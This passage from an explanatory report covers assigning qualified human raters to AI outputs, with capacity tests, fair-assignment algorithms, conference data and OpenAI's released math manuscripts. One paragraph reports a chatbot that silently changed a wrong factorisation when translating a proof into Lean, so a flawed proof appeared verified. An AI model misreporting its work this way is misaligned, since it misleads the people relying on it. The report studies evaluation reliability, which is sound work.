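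Husain accepts that larger organisations, and products that cover several subjects or cultures, may need more than one expert, although he thinks one is often enough even then. He also suggests that a team that seems to need five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. That may be true of a small company's product, but the developer of a general chatbot can't stop people from asking about chemotherapy and job dismissal in the same message.

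Having several raters per output also helps when the developer compares two versions of a model. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how to divide a budget between more items and more human raters per item. Accounting for differences between raters weakened the evidence that the systems differed, and collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to strengthen it. The study could use only the scarce datasets that identify each rater and have many ratings per item.

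The sensible quota therefore depends on the output. One competent rater is enough for a holiday email. A drug dose has a high harm tag, so two qualified raters and a third in reserve seem a reasonable minimum.

### Testing whether the pool is large enough

Suppose a developer has 100 outputs, of which 40 are medical, 30 legal and 30 general, and wants two qualified raters for each. The pool has 6 physicians, 8 lawyers and 16 generalists, who can each rate up to 10 outputs. Anyone can judge the general outputs. In total, the pool can supply 300 ratings, and the outputs need 200.

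| Subject | Ratings needed | Ratings the specialists can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80 | 60 |
| Legal | 60 | 80 |
| General | 60 | 160 from generalists alone |

The medical outputs are 20 ratings short. The generalists have room for another 100 ratings, but none of them can judge a medical answer.

With three separate subjects, a developer can spot this by subtraction. With hundreds of tags and raters who qualify for several of them, it needs a max-flow test, which treats ratings as something that flows through a network of pipes:

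1. A pipe runs from a starting point to each rater, with a capacity equal to that person's load limit.
2. A pipe of capacity 1 runs from each rater to every output that the rater is qualified to judge.
3. A pipe runs from each output to an end point, with a capacity equal to the output's quota.

A program then finds the largest flow from start to end. It begins by giving outputs to qualified raters who have room. When no rater qualified for an output has room, it looks for a chain of swaps. For example, a doctor who is also a lawyer might pass a legal question to another lawyer and take a medical one instead. When no chain of swaps can add another rating, the flow is as large as possible.

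If the largest flow equals the sum of the quotas, every output can have its full number of qualified raters. In the example, the largest flow is 180 but the quotas add up to 200, so no assignment can fill them all. The test doesn't show which qualified rater is best for each output, so that has to be decided during the assignment itself.

### Finding out which outputs are short

The shortage also has an exact location. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the start from the end, and the max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest flow equals the total capacity of the smallest such set. For rating, this means that the quotas can be filled if and only if every possible group of outputs satisfies

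sum of the group's quotas ≤ sum over all raters of min(load limit, number of outputs in the group that the rater can judge)

The developer can find a group that breaks the condition without checking every group, which would be impossible with 100 outputs. It starts from any output that still has too few raters after the max-flow program stops. It adds every qualified rater who isn't already rating that output, then every output those people are rating, and repeats both steps until there is nothing left to add. The collected outputs form the group. Here they are the 40 medical outputs, which need 80 ratings from six physicians who can supply 60.

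The "min" in the condition matters for rare subjects. If only one lawyer in the pool reads Polish, that lawyer may be able to rate ten outputs but can give the dismissal reply only one of the two ratings it needs.

Counting raters separately for each subject can hide a shortage when some raters are qualified in two subjects. Suppose the pool instead has nine people qualified in medicine and seven in law, each with a load limit of 10. Medicine needs 80 ratings and appears to have 90 available, while law needs 60 and appears to have 70. But three people are qualified in both, so there are only 13 specialists, who can supply 130 of the 140 ratings needed.

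Neither subject is short of raters by itself, but the smallest cut shows that the 70 medical and legal outputs together are. Hiring ten more generalists would not help, but hiring either one more doctor or one more lawyer would fix the shortage, because the raters with both qualifications can shift towards the other subject.

A pool that barely passes the test may fall short if one specialist drops out. In the first example, eight physicians could supply exactly the 80 medical ratings needed, so if one fell ill, the developer would be 10 short. The developer can check for this risk before the work starts by repeating the test with each specialist removed in turn.

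### Making up a shortage

Recruiting two more physicians is the most direct remedy, and would close the gap of 20 ratings without changing the standard or the workload. It is also the slowest, because the developer has to find and test them.

Raising the load limit from 10 to 14 ratings per physician would let the six existing physicians supply 84 ratings. If each rating takes half an hour, their longest session grows from five hours to seven. The developer should avoid GlobalLogic's approach of cutting the time for each output to get more ratings. Gold questions placed early and late in a session can show whether accuracy drops as people tire.

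The developer can also make each rating quicker. An assistant could find the relevant treatment guideline before the physician opens the output, or a generalist could take over the questions about clarity. The six physicians have 30 hours between them, so cutting each rating from 30 minutes to 22.5 would be enough. AI tools might do this more cheaply, but they can make raters' mistakes less independent. If two physicians rely on the same AI summary and it omits a drug interaction, their two ratings may provide little more information than one.

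Lowering the quota to one for the 20 medical outputs with the least potential for harm would reduce the number of ratings needed to exactly 60, but those outputs would lose the check of a second opinion. The developer should also record the original quota, because otherwise reported coverage would rise from 80% to 100% even though nobody had rated anything more carefully.

If none of this is possible, some outputs will not get both ratings. The physicians could give 30 medical outputs two ratings each and leave 10 with none, for 90% overall coverage. Spreading the same 60 ratings over all 40 medical outputs would leave 20 with only one rating each and reduce coverage to 80%. The max-flow program scores both choices equally because it counts ratings, not fully rated outputs.

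Which outputs to leave unrated depends on the purpose. For an evaluation report, the developer should choose them at random. If physicians rate 30 of 40 answers and find 27 correct, the number correct among all 40 could be anywhere from 27 to 37, but random selection gives good reason to expect about 36. If the developer left out the hardest answers, the reported accuracy of 90% would be too high. For answers that people are about to act on, physicians should read the most dangerous ones first.

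Counting less-qualified people as qualified would only hide the shortage, as the change to the Gemini skipping rule did.

### What experts cost

Most public figures on experts' pay come from the firms that supply them. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected several from Mercor, the recruiting firm:

| Work | Pay per hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
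| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's compilation from job sites |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's compilation from job sites |

Two of its contractors gave Fast Company figures that roughly fit. An Italian lawyer said his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour, and a doctor said his rate matched his pay as a doctor. Workers don't always receive the advertised rate, though. Dagens PS also cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a different company, which advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling data in Swedish. Workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

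If these rates are roughly right, experts are often good value. Nine average trainers cost $279 per hour of reading, more than one physician at the top advertised rate. Even at $12 an hour each, nine people cost $108, about the same as the cheapest physician. This comparison assumes that everyone takes equally long and that the nine make independent mistakes, an assumption that favours the nine. But three trainers with an accuracy of 0.8 would cost $93 and do almost as well as a physician with an accuracy of 0.9, so a developer should not pay for a physician when moderately skilled people can judge the output.

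A shortage of experts is harder to establish. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Mercor profits when customers believe experts are scarce. It also decides whom to accept, so its own screening may cause part of the shortage.

A developer needs to know how many hours a qualified person in a given subject will actually work, and the size of a supplier's network doesn't show that either. Dagens PS puts Mercor's network at over 100,000 professionals, whereas Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims more than five million experts. The two figures probably count different things, such as people with a profession and people with an account. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, which at its stated average of $111 an hour would buy about 36,000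 hours, or 4,500 full working days.

### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families. Each manuscript needs a reader who knows its branch of mathematics, and spending more on hiring can't quickly increase the number of such readers. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised areas is "hard to establish without expert review".

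Computers can do part of the work. A person or an AI can write out a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows. Mathematicians turned to such tools partly because human checking can fail on very long proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres and still couldn't certify all of it.

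About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was concerned about the ones without Lean versions.

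People still have work to do after a successful Lean check, because the Lean proof may differ from the proof it was meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 and a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

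Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had released this proof separately in September. One bound claimed in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

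Lean therefore replaces the specialist who checks each step of a formal proof, but people still need to check that the formal theorem means what the paper claims and judge whether the result is new or important. Suppose each of the 372 families has one main result and the developer wants two specialists to check each result for correctness, which takes 744 readings. If Lean covers 42% of the results, or about 156, and each of those needs only one person to compare the formal theorem with the written claim, the total falls by about a fifth, to 588.

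Poor writing also wastes scarce experts' time. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". He was presumably as well qualified as anyone to judge the paper, but it still didn't get a useful evaluation.

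OpenAI arranged expert readers in advance for some of its next results, in late October. Inc. Russia, citing The Verge, reports that three complexity theorists agreed to check a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also gave a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, to a committee of five physicists. The committee members have said they want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it, and other specialists cannot check it until then.

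## Computing the assignment

A developer whose rater pool passes the max-flow test still has to choose among many possible assignments. With 20 raters, 20 outputs and one output per rater, there are about 2.4 billion billion.

### The problem in symbols

The developer makes a yes-or-no choice for every pair of a rater i and an output j. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if rater i gets output j and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢⱼ be that rater's expertise score for that output. If output j has a quota of qⱼ and rater i has a load limit of Lᵢ, an assignment has to satisfy these conditions:

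- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every output
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢ for every rater
- xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever rater i has a conflict of interest with output j

A person who wrote the human answer in a comparison should not choose between it and the model's answer, because they have a conflict of interest, as conference reviewers do with their own papers.

Raters who fail a minimum have a score of 0, but a program that must fill every quota will still use them if nobody else is free. The developer should rule out these rater-output pairs as if they were conflicts. If there are too few qualified raters, the developer should also change the "=" in the first condition to "≤", so that the program leaves unfilled places visibly empty.

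### Total score and worst score

In symbols, a total-score assignment maximises:

total score = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

A max-min assignment maximises:

worst score = the smallest value of Σᵢ sᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all outputs j

*PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018) shows the difference with a small example, given here with raters and outputs in place of reviewers and papers. Every quota and load limit is one.

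| | Output a | Output b | Output c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rater 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

There are six possible assignments. Outputs a and b have identical scores, so only three of the six need listing:

| Output a | Output b | Output c | Total score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rater 1 | Rater 3 | Rater 2 | 1.45 | 0.2 |
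| Rater 3 | Rater 2 | Rater 1 | 1.25 | 0 |

The first row is the total-score assignment, and the second row is the max-min assignment. The first row's total is 0.05 higher because it gives output b to a rater who knows nothing about it.

Two very different assignments can have the same total score. *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints* (Kobren, Saha and McCallum, 2019) gives an example with four papers and four reviewers. Two reviewers score 0.9 on every paper and the other two score 0.1. Each paper needs two reviewers, and each reviewer takes two papers. If the strong reviewers both take the same two papers, those papers have combined scores of 1.8 and the others have 0.2, for a total of 4.0. The total is also 4.0 if every paper gets one strong reviewer and one weak one, but then each paper has a combined score of 1.0.

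A max-min program would choose the second assignment, which a developer may not want because a max-min assignment can have lower coverage than the alternative. If a rater needs a score of 0.6 to qualify, the first assignment gives two of the four outputs their full quota of qualified raters, while the second gives none of them a full quota. A developer who thinks one qualified rater is enough should set the quota to one, so that the two strong raters can cover all four outputs.

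### Why the scores are added up

Both objectives add the scores of an output's raters. Stelmakh and colleagues justify this with a statistical model, in which a reviewer's mark equals the paper's true quality plus a random error, and the error tends to be smaller when the expertise score is higher. If the variance of the error is 1 − s, the average of q marks has a variance of

(q − combined score) / q²

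With three raters, this is 0.33 for a combined score of 0 and 0.10 for a combined score of 2.1. Raising the lowest combined score therefore makes the least reliable average more reliable. The model applies only when errors are independent and average to zero, so it does not cover raters who all believe the same myth.

PeerReview4All, the algorithm that Stelmakh and colleagues propose, also lets the developer transform the scores before adding them. For questions with a right answer, the logarithmic voting weight is a natural choice. Adding plain scores would rank five raters with an accuracy of 0.6 above a group with one rater at 0.9 and four who guess, but adding voting weights correctly ranks the second group higher.

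### Finding the total-score assignment

A computer can find a total-score assignment quickly, even for thousands of outputs. It temporarily allows fractional assignments by letting each xᵢⱼ be any number between 0 and 1. This turns the task into a linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial software solves well.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* that at least one of the best solutions always consists of whole numbers, so allowing fractions of a rater doesn't change the best achievable total. To see why, suppose that two outputs each get half of the same two raters. Giving each output one whole rater changes the total by some amount, and giving each the other rater instead changes it by the opposite amount, so one of these two assignments must be at least as good as the split.

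The max-flow network can produce the same answer. The developer gives each connection between a rater and an output a weight equal to minus the expertise score, and the program looks for the way to fill every quota with the lowest total weight.

Half-raters do cause trouble with the max-min objective. In the three-by-three example, outputs a and b could each get half of rater 1 and half of rater 2, while output c gets rater 3. The worst score would be 0.5, which no assignment of whole raters can match. An older method by Naveen Garg and colleagues starts from a solution like this and rounds it to whole numbers. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, it gives either a or b to rater 2, with a score of 0.

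### How PeerReview4All works

PeerReview4All uses whole raters throughout. It runs the max-flow test on a network that starts with no pipes between raters and outputs, then adds them gradually:

1. Choose a number k, starting at 1. The algorithm will first find k raters for every output, then fill the rest of the quota.
2. Add pairs of raters and outputs to the network in falling order of score. Stop as soon as every output can have k raters within the load limits, and assign those raters.
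3. Deduct these assignments from the load limits, rule out the pairs already in use, and repeat step 2 for the remaining places in the quota.
4. Do the same for every other k up to the full quota. Of the resulting assignments, keep the one with the highest worst score.
5. Make the assignment final for the worst-served output, or for all of them if several tie. Remove those outputs and deduct their raters' work from the load limits.
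6. Return to step 1 with the remaining outputs, until every output has its final raters. The assignment from the previous round stays in the comparison, so the worst score never falls.

In the three-by-three example the quota is one, so k can only be 1. The first round goes like this:

| Pairs added | Score | Outputs that can have a rater at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 with a, b and c | 1 | 1 |
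| Rater 3 with c | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rater 3 with a and b | 0.25 | 2 |
| Rater 2 with c | 0.2 | 3 |

The network now has a full flow, and the algorithm stops before it adds rater 2's zero scores for a and b. Output c is the worst served, so the algorithm fixes its assignment to rater 2. In the second round, raters 1 and 3 remain for outputs a and b. One output gets rater 3 with a score of 0.25, and the other gets rater 1. The total is 1.45 and the worst score is 0.2.

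The algorithm tries different values of k because looking for all the raters at once can lead to a poor assignment when the quota is larger than one. In Kobren and colleagues' example, each paper needs two reviewers. If the algorithm looks for both at once (k = 2), it has to add every pair down to a score of 0.1 before it finds a full flow. The network then allows any assignment, including the one in which two papers get only weak reviewers. With k = 1, the algorithm stops adding pairs at 0.9 and gives each paper one strong reviewer. It then adds a weak reviewer to each paper, so every paper has a combined score of 1.0.

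Several full flows may be possible when the algorithm stops. Stelmakh and colleagues choose the one with the highest total score, which keeps the average high without lowering the guarantee on the worst score.

A program can guess a cut-off score, test the network with only the pairs above it, and then raise the cut-off if a full flow exists or lower it if not. This takes only about 20 tests even with a million different scores, so the program doesn't have to add the pairs one by one.

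### How close it gets to the best assignment

When the quota is one, PeerReview4All finds an assignment whose lowest score is as high as possible. Before the last step, the network already contained every pair with a higher score, and those pairs were not enough to give every output a rater.

With larger quotas, the problem becomes much harder. Garg and colleagues proved in 2010 that finding a max-min assignment is NP-hard, even if the quota is two and the scores take only three values. No known method solves every large NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

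PeerReview4All therefore guarantees only that, when each output gets q raters, the lowest combined score is at least 1/q of the best possible one. To prove this, let t be the highest cut-off at which every output can have one rater who scores at least t. The algorithm finds such raters when k = 1, so every output has a combined score of at least t. But in any assignment, some output has no rater who scores above t, so its q raters have a combined score of at most qt.

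For a quota of three, a third of the best possible score would be a poor result. The algorithm reached less than half of the best possible worst score in a simulation that Stelmakh and colleagues designed to defeat it, but at least 98% on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference.

The algorithm continues past the worst-served output because some outputs are a poor match for every rater. Once an exact max-min program has maximized the score of such an output, improving the others does not raise its objective. In one simulation, in which four-fifths of the scores were zero, the exact program and PeerReview4All reached the same worst score, but the total was 309 for PeerReview4All and 175 for the exact program. The total-score assignment reached 311, so continuing recovered nearly all of the total score that the exact program lost.

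### FairIR and FairFlow

Kobren and colleagues instead have the developer set a floor T. Among the assignments that give every output a combined score of at least T, the program looks for the one with the highest total score. It can also set a minimum load for each rater, which spreads the work more evenly.

Setting a minimum score for each rater-output pair would be simpler, but Kobren and colleagues warn that often no assignment can then fill every quota. A minimum on the combined score of an output's raters lets a strong rater make up for a weak one. That flexibility is useful for reviewing papers, but for an output about a drug dose it is a reason to keep the minimum for each rater as well.

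This problem is also NP-hard, so they offer two ways to solve it approximately. FairIR starts by allowing half-raters and removes them in stages:

1. Solve the linear program and fix every value that comes out as exactly 0 or 1.
2. If some output has no more than three fractional raters left, drop its floor.
3. If there is no such output, find a rater with no more than two fractional outputs left and drop that person's load limits.
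4. Solve the program again, and repeat until every value is 0 or 1.

The algorithm drops a condition only when few choices remain, which limits the damage. Each rater's load is at most one output above or below their limits, and the total score is at least as high as in the best assignment that meets every condition. An output can still fall short of the floor by as much as the highest single score in the table. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the floor is 0.77, an output could get a score of 0, so this part of the guarantee doesn't help when good raters are scarce.

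FairFlow starts with the total-score assignment and repairs it. It sorts the outputs into those that reach the floor, those that miss it by no more than the highest single score, and those that miss it by more. It removes the weakest rater from each output in the worst group. Another flow calculation then moves raters from better-served outputs to worse-served ones, taking at most one from each, and a final one fills any places this leaves empty. FairFlow repeats the process until the worst group is empty or stops shrinking. It doesn't guarantee fairness, but it is faster than FairIR.

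Both methods need a value for T, which Kobren and colleagues usually found by trying a value, then moving up or down by half the remaining range, ten times in all.

### Results on conference data

Kobren and colleagues compared the methods on data from CVPR 2017, a computer-vision conference with 2,623 papers and 1,373 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviewers, and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a paper's combined score could be at most 3.

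| Method | Worst score | Mean combined score | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-score | 0 | 2.08 | 47 seconds |
| PeerReview4All, first round only | 0.77 | 1.96 | 54 minutes |
| FairIR | 0.27 | 2.05 | 10 minutes |
| FairFlow | 0.77 | 1.69 | 4 minutes |

The total-score assignment gave at least one paper three reviewers with no measurable expertise in it. PeerReview4All raised the lowest total score for any paper to 0.77 and lowered the mean by about 6%, which seems worthwhile. FairFlow reached the same lowest score much sooner but lowered the mean by 19%. But a total of 0.77 averages only about 0.26 per reviewer, so a developer who requires at least 0.6 would not consider all three reviewers qualified.

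The choice of method mattered much less at MIDL, a small medical-imaging conference with 118 papers and 177 reviewers. The total-score assignment had a worst score of 0.90, and the other methods had worst scores between 0.92 and 0.94. One likely reason is that MIDL had more spare capacity. It needed 354 reviews and its reviewers could have written 708, whereas CVPR needed 7,869 and its reviewers could write at most 8,238.

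A second test at MIDL supports this explanation. Kobren and colleagues required every reviewer to take at least two papers. These minimums added up to exactly the 354 reviews needed, so no reviewer could take more than two. The worst score of the total-score assignment fell from 0.90 to 0, while FairIR reached 0.35 and FairFlow 0.19. Kobren and colleagues left out PeerReview4All because it cannot handle minimum loads.

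These experiments show how well each program distributes expertise scores. They cannot show whether the reviews got better, since papers have no verified answers.

### The flag experiment

Stelmakh and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them the flags of 60 countries, ten from each of six regions. Participants chose the country for each flag from five options.

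The researchers then simulated an assignment 1,000 times:

1. They picked eight flags at random in each region as gold questions. The other two flags in each region, twelve in all, were the outputs.
2. They scored each worker in each region by the share of its eight gold questions that the worker had answered correctly.
3. They drew 40 workers at random and assigned three to each of the twelve flags, with no more than two flags per worker.
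4. They took a majority vote on each flag and counted ties as mistakes.

Because every worker had already answered every question, the researchers could look up what any assignment would have produced.

| Assignment | Share of flags wrong |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.4% |
| Total-score | 11.3% |
| Exact max-min | 11.0% |
| Garg and colleagues' method | 10.8% |
| PeerReview4All | 10.5% |

About 97% of PeerReview4All's improvement over random assignment came from matching workers to flags, rather than from the choice of matching method. Switching from total-score to PeerReview4All reduced error by less than one percentage point. All 1,000 repetitions drew on the same small group of people, so the best four methods might have ranked differently with another group.

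The flag experiment left little room for the methods to differ. The reported scores fit a scale on which three perfect workers would have a combined score of 24, and the worst-served flag averaged 20.8 under the total-score assignment and 21.6 under PeerReview4All. The workers also had capacity for 80 answers when only 36 were needed. Stelmakh and colleagues expect larger gains where expertise varies more, as it does among reviewers. The CVPR results make that plausible, but the flag experiment doesn't test it.

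This experiment is still the closest of these to rating AI outputs, since it used paid workers, gold questions and separate scores for each subject. But each flag question has one correct answer, which a person either knows or doesn't. None of these studies assigned raters to chatbot replies. A developer could repeat the experiment by having a group of raters all judge the same few hundred verified outputs and then simulating different assignments.

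### Does this waste experts on hopeless outputs?

A max-min assignment can send a scarce expert to an output that nobody in the pool can judge. Suppose a cardiologist and a nurse can each take one more output, and the two outputs left are a cardiology answer and an answer about a rare plant poison.

| | Cardiology answer | Plant poison answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.1 |

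The max-min assignment gives the poison answer to the cardiologist and the cardiology answer to the nurse, because this raises the worst score from 0.1 to 0.2. If a qualified rater needs a score of at least 0.6, neither output has one, whereas the total-score assignment would have given one output a qualified rater. Optimizing the remaining outputs after the worst-served one doesn't help, because the algorithm has already assigned the cardiologist by then.

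The objection is correct about this case, but the developer can avoid the problem by first using the minimum scores and the supply test to find and remove outputs that no available rater can judge. The developer should record these outputs as unrated and look for a toxicologist, then run the max-min assignment on the rest.

Going back to maximizing the total score would solve the problem, but it would assign weak raters to unusual outputs that better raters could judge reasonably well. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated 80 ordinary papers and 20 unusual ones, with four reviewers each. Expert reviewers scored 0.9 on the ordinary papers and 0.5 on the unusual ones, while weak reviewers scored 0.5 and 0.15. The total-score assignment gave every unusual paper four weak reviewers, for a combined score of 0.6. PeerReview4All gave each one four experts, for a combined score of 2.0, and the total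 across all papers fell only from 300 to 296. If the weak reviewers were spread evenly over the ordinary papers, each of those papers would still have three experts.

A developer can also directly limit how much of the total score is given up for fairness. Aziz and Mattei (2019), in *The Constrained Round Robin Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation*, describe a method that lets the designer set a minimum total score for the assignment and lower it to get a fairer result. For example, a developer might accept a 2% loss in the total but not a 20% loss.

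Neither objective accounts for whether another opinion would change the verdict. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes sending spare reviewers to papers near the line between acceptance and rejection, where an extra review is most likely to matter. This is a sensible way to assign the raters left over after every output has its quota. However, the fact that an output doesn't look borderline is a poor reason to give it less than its quota, because a fluent wrong answer may not look borderline to a non-expert.

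### Newer algorithms

Payan and Zick (2021), in *I Will Have Order! Optimizing Orders for Fair Reviewer Assignment*, replace the max-min objective with a rule that compares papers. No paper may have a higher combined score with another paper's reviewers, after one of them is removed, than with its own. Papers take turns receiving their best available reviewer, and the program skips any choice that would break the rule.

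The order of the turns matters. Suppose one paper scores 5 with either of two reviewers, and another scores 10 with the first reviewer and 0 with the second. If the flexible paper goes first and takes the first reviewer, the total is 5. If it goes second, the total is 15. Payan and Zick's program builds a good order by adding papers one at a time. On data from three conferences, it was considerably faster than the only other method with comparable fairness.

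However, the program may stop before filling every quota, which would leave some outputs with too few ratings. Payan and Zick guarantee a complete assignment if there are at least as many reviewers as reviews needed. With 10,000 outputs and a quota of two, that would require 20,000 raters. Few developers who expect each person to rate many outputs will have that many.

Cui and colleagues designed RAMP for very large conferences. It gives each reviewer-paper pair a probability and then draws the assignment at random, which makes it harder for a dishonest reviewer to get a particular paper. It also rewards variety among a paper's reviewers, such as in where they live, and discourages choosing two who have written together. In a test with artificial data for 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, it reduced the number of co-author pairs reviewing the same paper from 163 to 21. The total score was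 2.6% lower than in the ordinary total-score assignment.

Organisers have used a simpler randomised method at a real conference. Xu, Fang and colleagues reported on the blog of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that the method kept 98% of the default assignment's quality while limiting any pair's chance of being matched to 90%.

For RAMP, Cui and colleagues measured the total score, variety and resistance to cheating, but not the outcome for the worst-served paper. Their method for senior reviewers is still useful for coverage. It first assigns senior reviewers alone, so that every paper gets one, and then fills the remaining places with junior reviewers. In a test with 2,446 papers, this gave every paper a senior reviewer. Merely rewarding the program for including a senior reviewer achieved this for about 82% of papers, with a total score only 0.2% higher. A developer could similarly assign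 one specialist to each output before adding generalists to judge its clarity.

### Choosing by size and running time

For a few hundred outputs, PeerReview4All is a good default if raters are scarce. Running it in full on MIDL's 118 papers took about five minutes. *Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (2025) applies it beyond scientific papers, to assign judges in a large startup competition. If raters need minimum loads, FairIR is the better choice at this size.

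Running time starts to matter at several thousand outputs. Kobren and colleagues tested four methods on a laptop, using data from CVPR 2018 with 5,062 papers and 2,840 reviewers. The total-score assignment took 4 minutes, FairFlow took 15, FairIR took just over an hour, and a single round of PeerReview4All took almost two and a half hours. A conference can wait that long because it makes its main assignment only once. But a developer that collects 200,000 ratings a day, with two per output, has about 4,200 new outputs to assign every hour. On that laptop, only the first two methods would finish before the next hour's batch arrived. Faster computers and better code would help, and Stelmakh and colleagues call their own implementation of PeerReview4All naive.

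Memory also limits batch size. A table for 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers has 440 million cells, and Cui and colleagues found that even machines with 512 gigabytes of memory could not handle it. They kept only the 1,000 best reviewers for each paper and the 1,000 best papers for each reviewer, which leaves at most 42 million cells. The total-score assignment then took about 10 minutes, and RAMP took 18. Keeping the best reviewers for each paper is essential because a paper on an unusual subject might not be among any reviewer's best 1,000.

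A developer can often avoid such large tables by splitting the work. If no rater reads both Polish and Japanese, the outputs in those languages need different raters, so a program can assign them separately without making either assignment worse. It can then use PeerReview4All for the few hundred outputs that need scarce specialists and a total-score assignment for the holiday emails.

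## Assigning raters when the expertise scores are wrong

The total-score program, PeerReview4All and FairIR treat expertise scores as correct. Those scores come from short tests, CVs and text matching, so many of them are wrong. A program that searches for high scores tends to find the ones that are too high, so the errors don't simply average out.

### Why programs pick overrated raters

Suppose ten raters each judge 70% of medical answers correctly, and each takes a test of eight gold questions. Some will score above 70% by luck. The top score among the ten averages about 92%, and there is a 45% chance that at least one rater gets all eight right. A developer who gives the work to the top scorer would therefore expect about 92% accuracy but get 70%.

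The choice does no harm here because all ten are equally good, but it does when a better rater is available. Suppose an eleventh person, whose true accuracy is 0.8, has answered 80 of 100 questions correctly. About 95% of the time, at least one of the other ten will have a higher score, from getting 7 or 8 of only eight questions right. The program then chooses a less accurate rater over the best one in the pool.

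Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the true value of the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their 2007 correction changed some of the simulated figures but not the finding that the shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move apart. The curse is therefore worst in a pool of similar raters, where luck decides who gets the top score. It also grows with the size of the pool. Among a hundred raters with an accuracy of 0.7, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score.

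The same effect makes a bad assignment look good afterwards. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani and Bastani (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science* and found that all but two estimated the benefit of their policy in a way that the winner's curse inflates. The usual defences were that the model was accurate, that the historical data came from random assignment, or that the evaluation used separate data. Bastani and Bastani prove that the reported benefit can be large and false even when all three hold. They also built a simulation of refugee matching in which no policy can beat random assignment, so any reported gain is false.

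A developer therefore shouldn't use an assignment's total expertise score as evidence of how good the ratings will be, because the program picked those pairs of raters and outputs for their high scores.

### Full coverage on paper

Wrong scores do the most damage when they determine who counts as qualified. Suppose 20% of the applicants in a subject are qualified, and 90% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the rest pass a test. Out of 1,000 applicants, 180 qualified and 160 unqualified people pass, so only 53% of those who pass are qualified.

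The developer now gives each of 1,000 outputs three of these raters, drawn independently. The chance that none of the three is qualified is (160/340)³, or 10.4%. About 104 outputs have nobody who can judge them, although the records show full coverage. A test that passes only 5% of unqualified applicants lowers this to about 6:

| Qualified raters among the three | Outputs if 20% of unqualified applicants pass | Outputs if 5% pass |
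|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 6 |
| One | 352 | 81 |
| Two | 396 | 365 |
| Three | 148 | 548 |

True coverage, which requires all three raters to be qualified, is 15% with the first test and 55% with the second, compared with a recorded coverage of 100%.

Keeping unqualified people out helps more than letting every qualified person in. If the first test passed all the qualified applicants instead of 90%, the number of outputs with no qualified rater would fall only from 104 to 88. A stricter test will usually turn away some qualified people too, but the developer can accept this, because even if the second test passed only 75% of qualified applicants, about 9 outputs would have no qualified rater.

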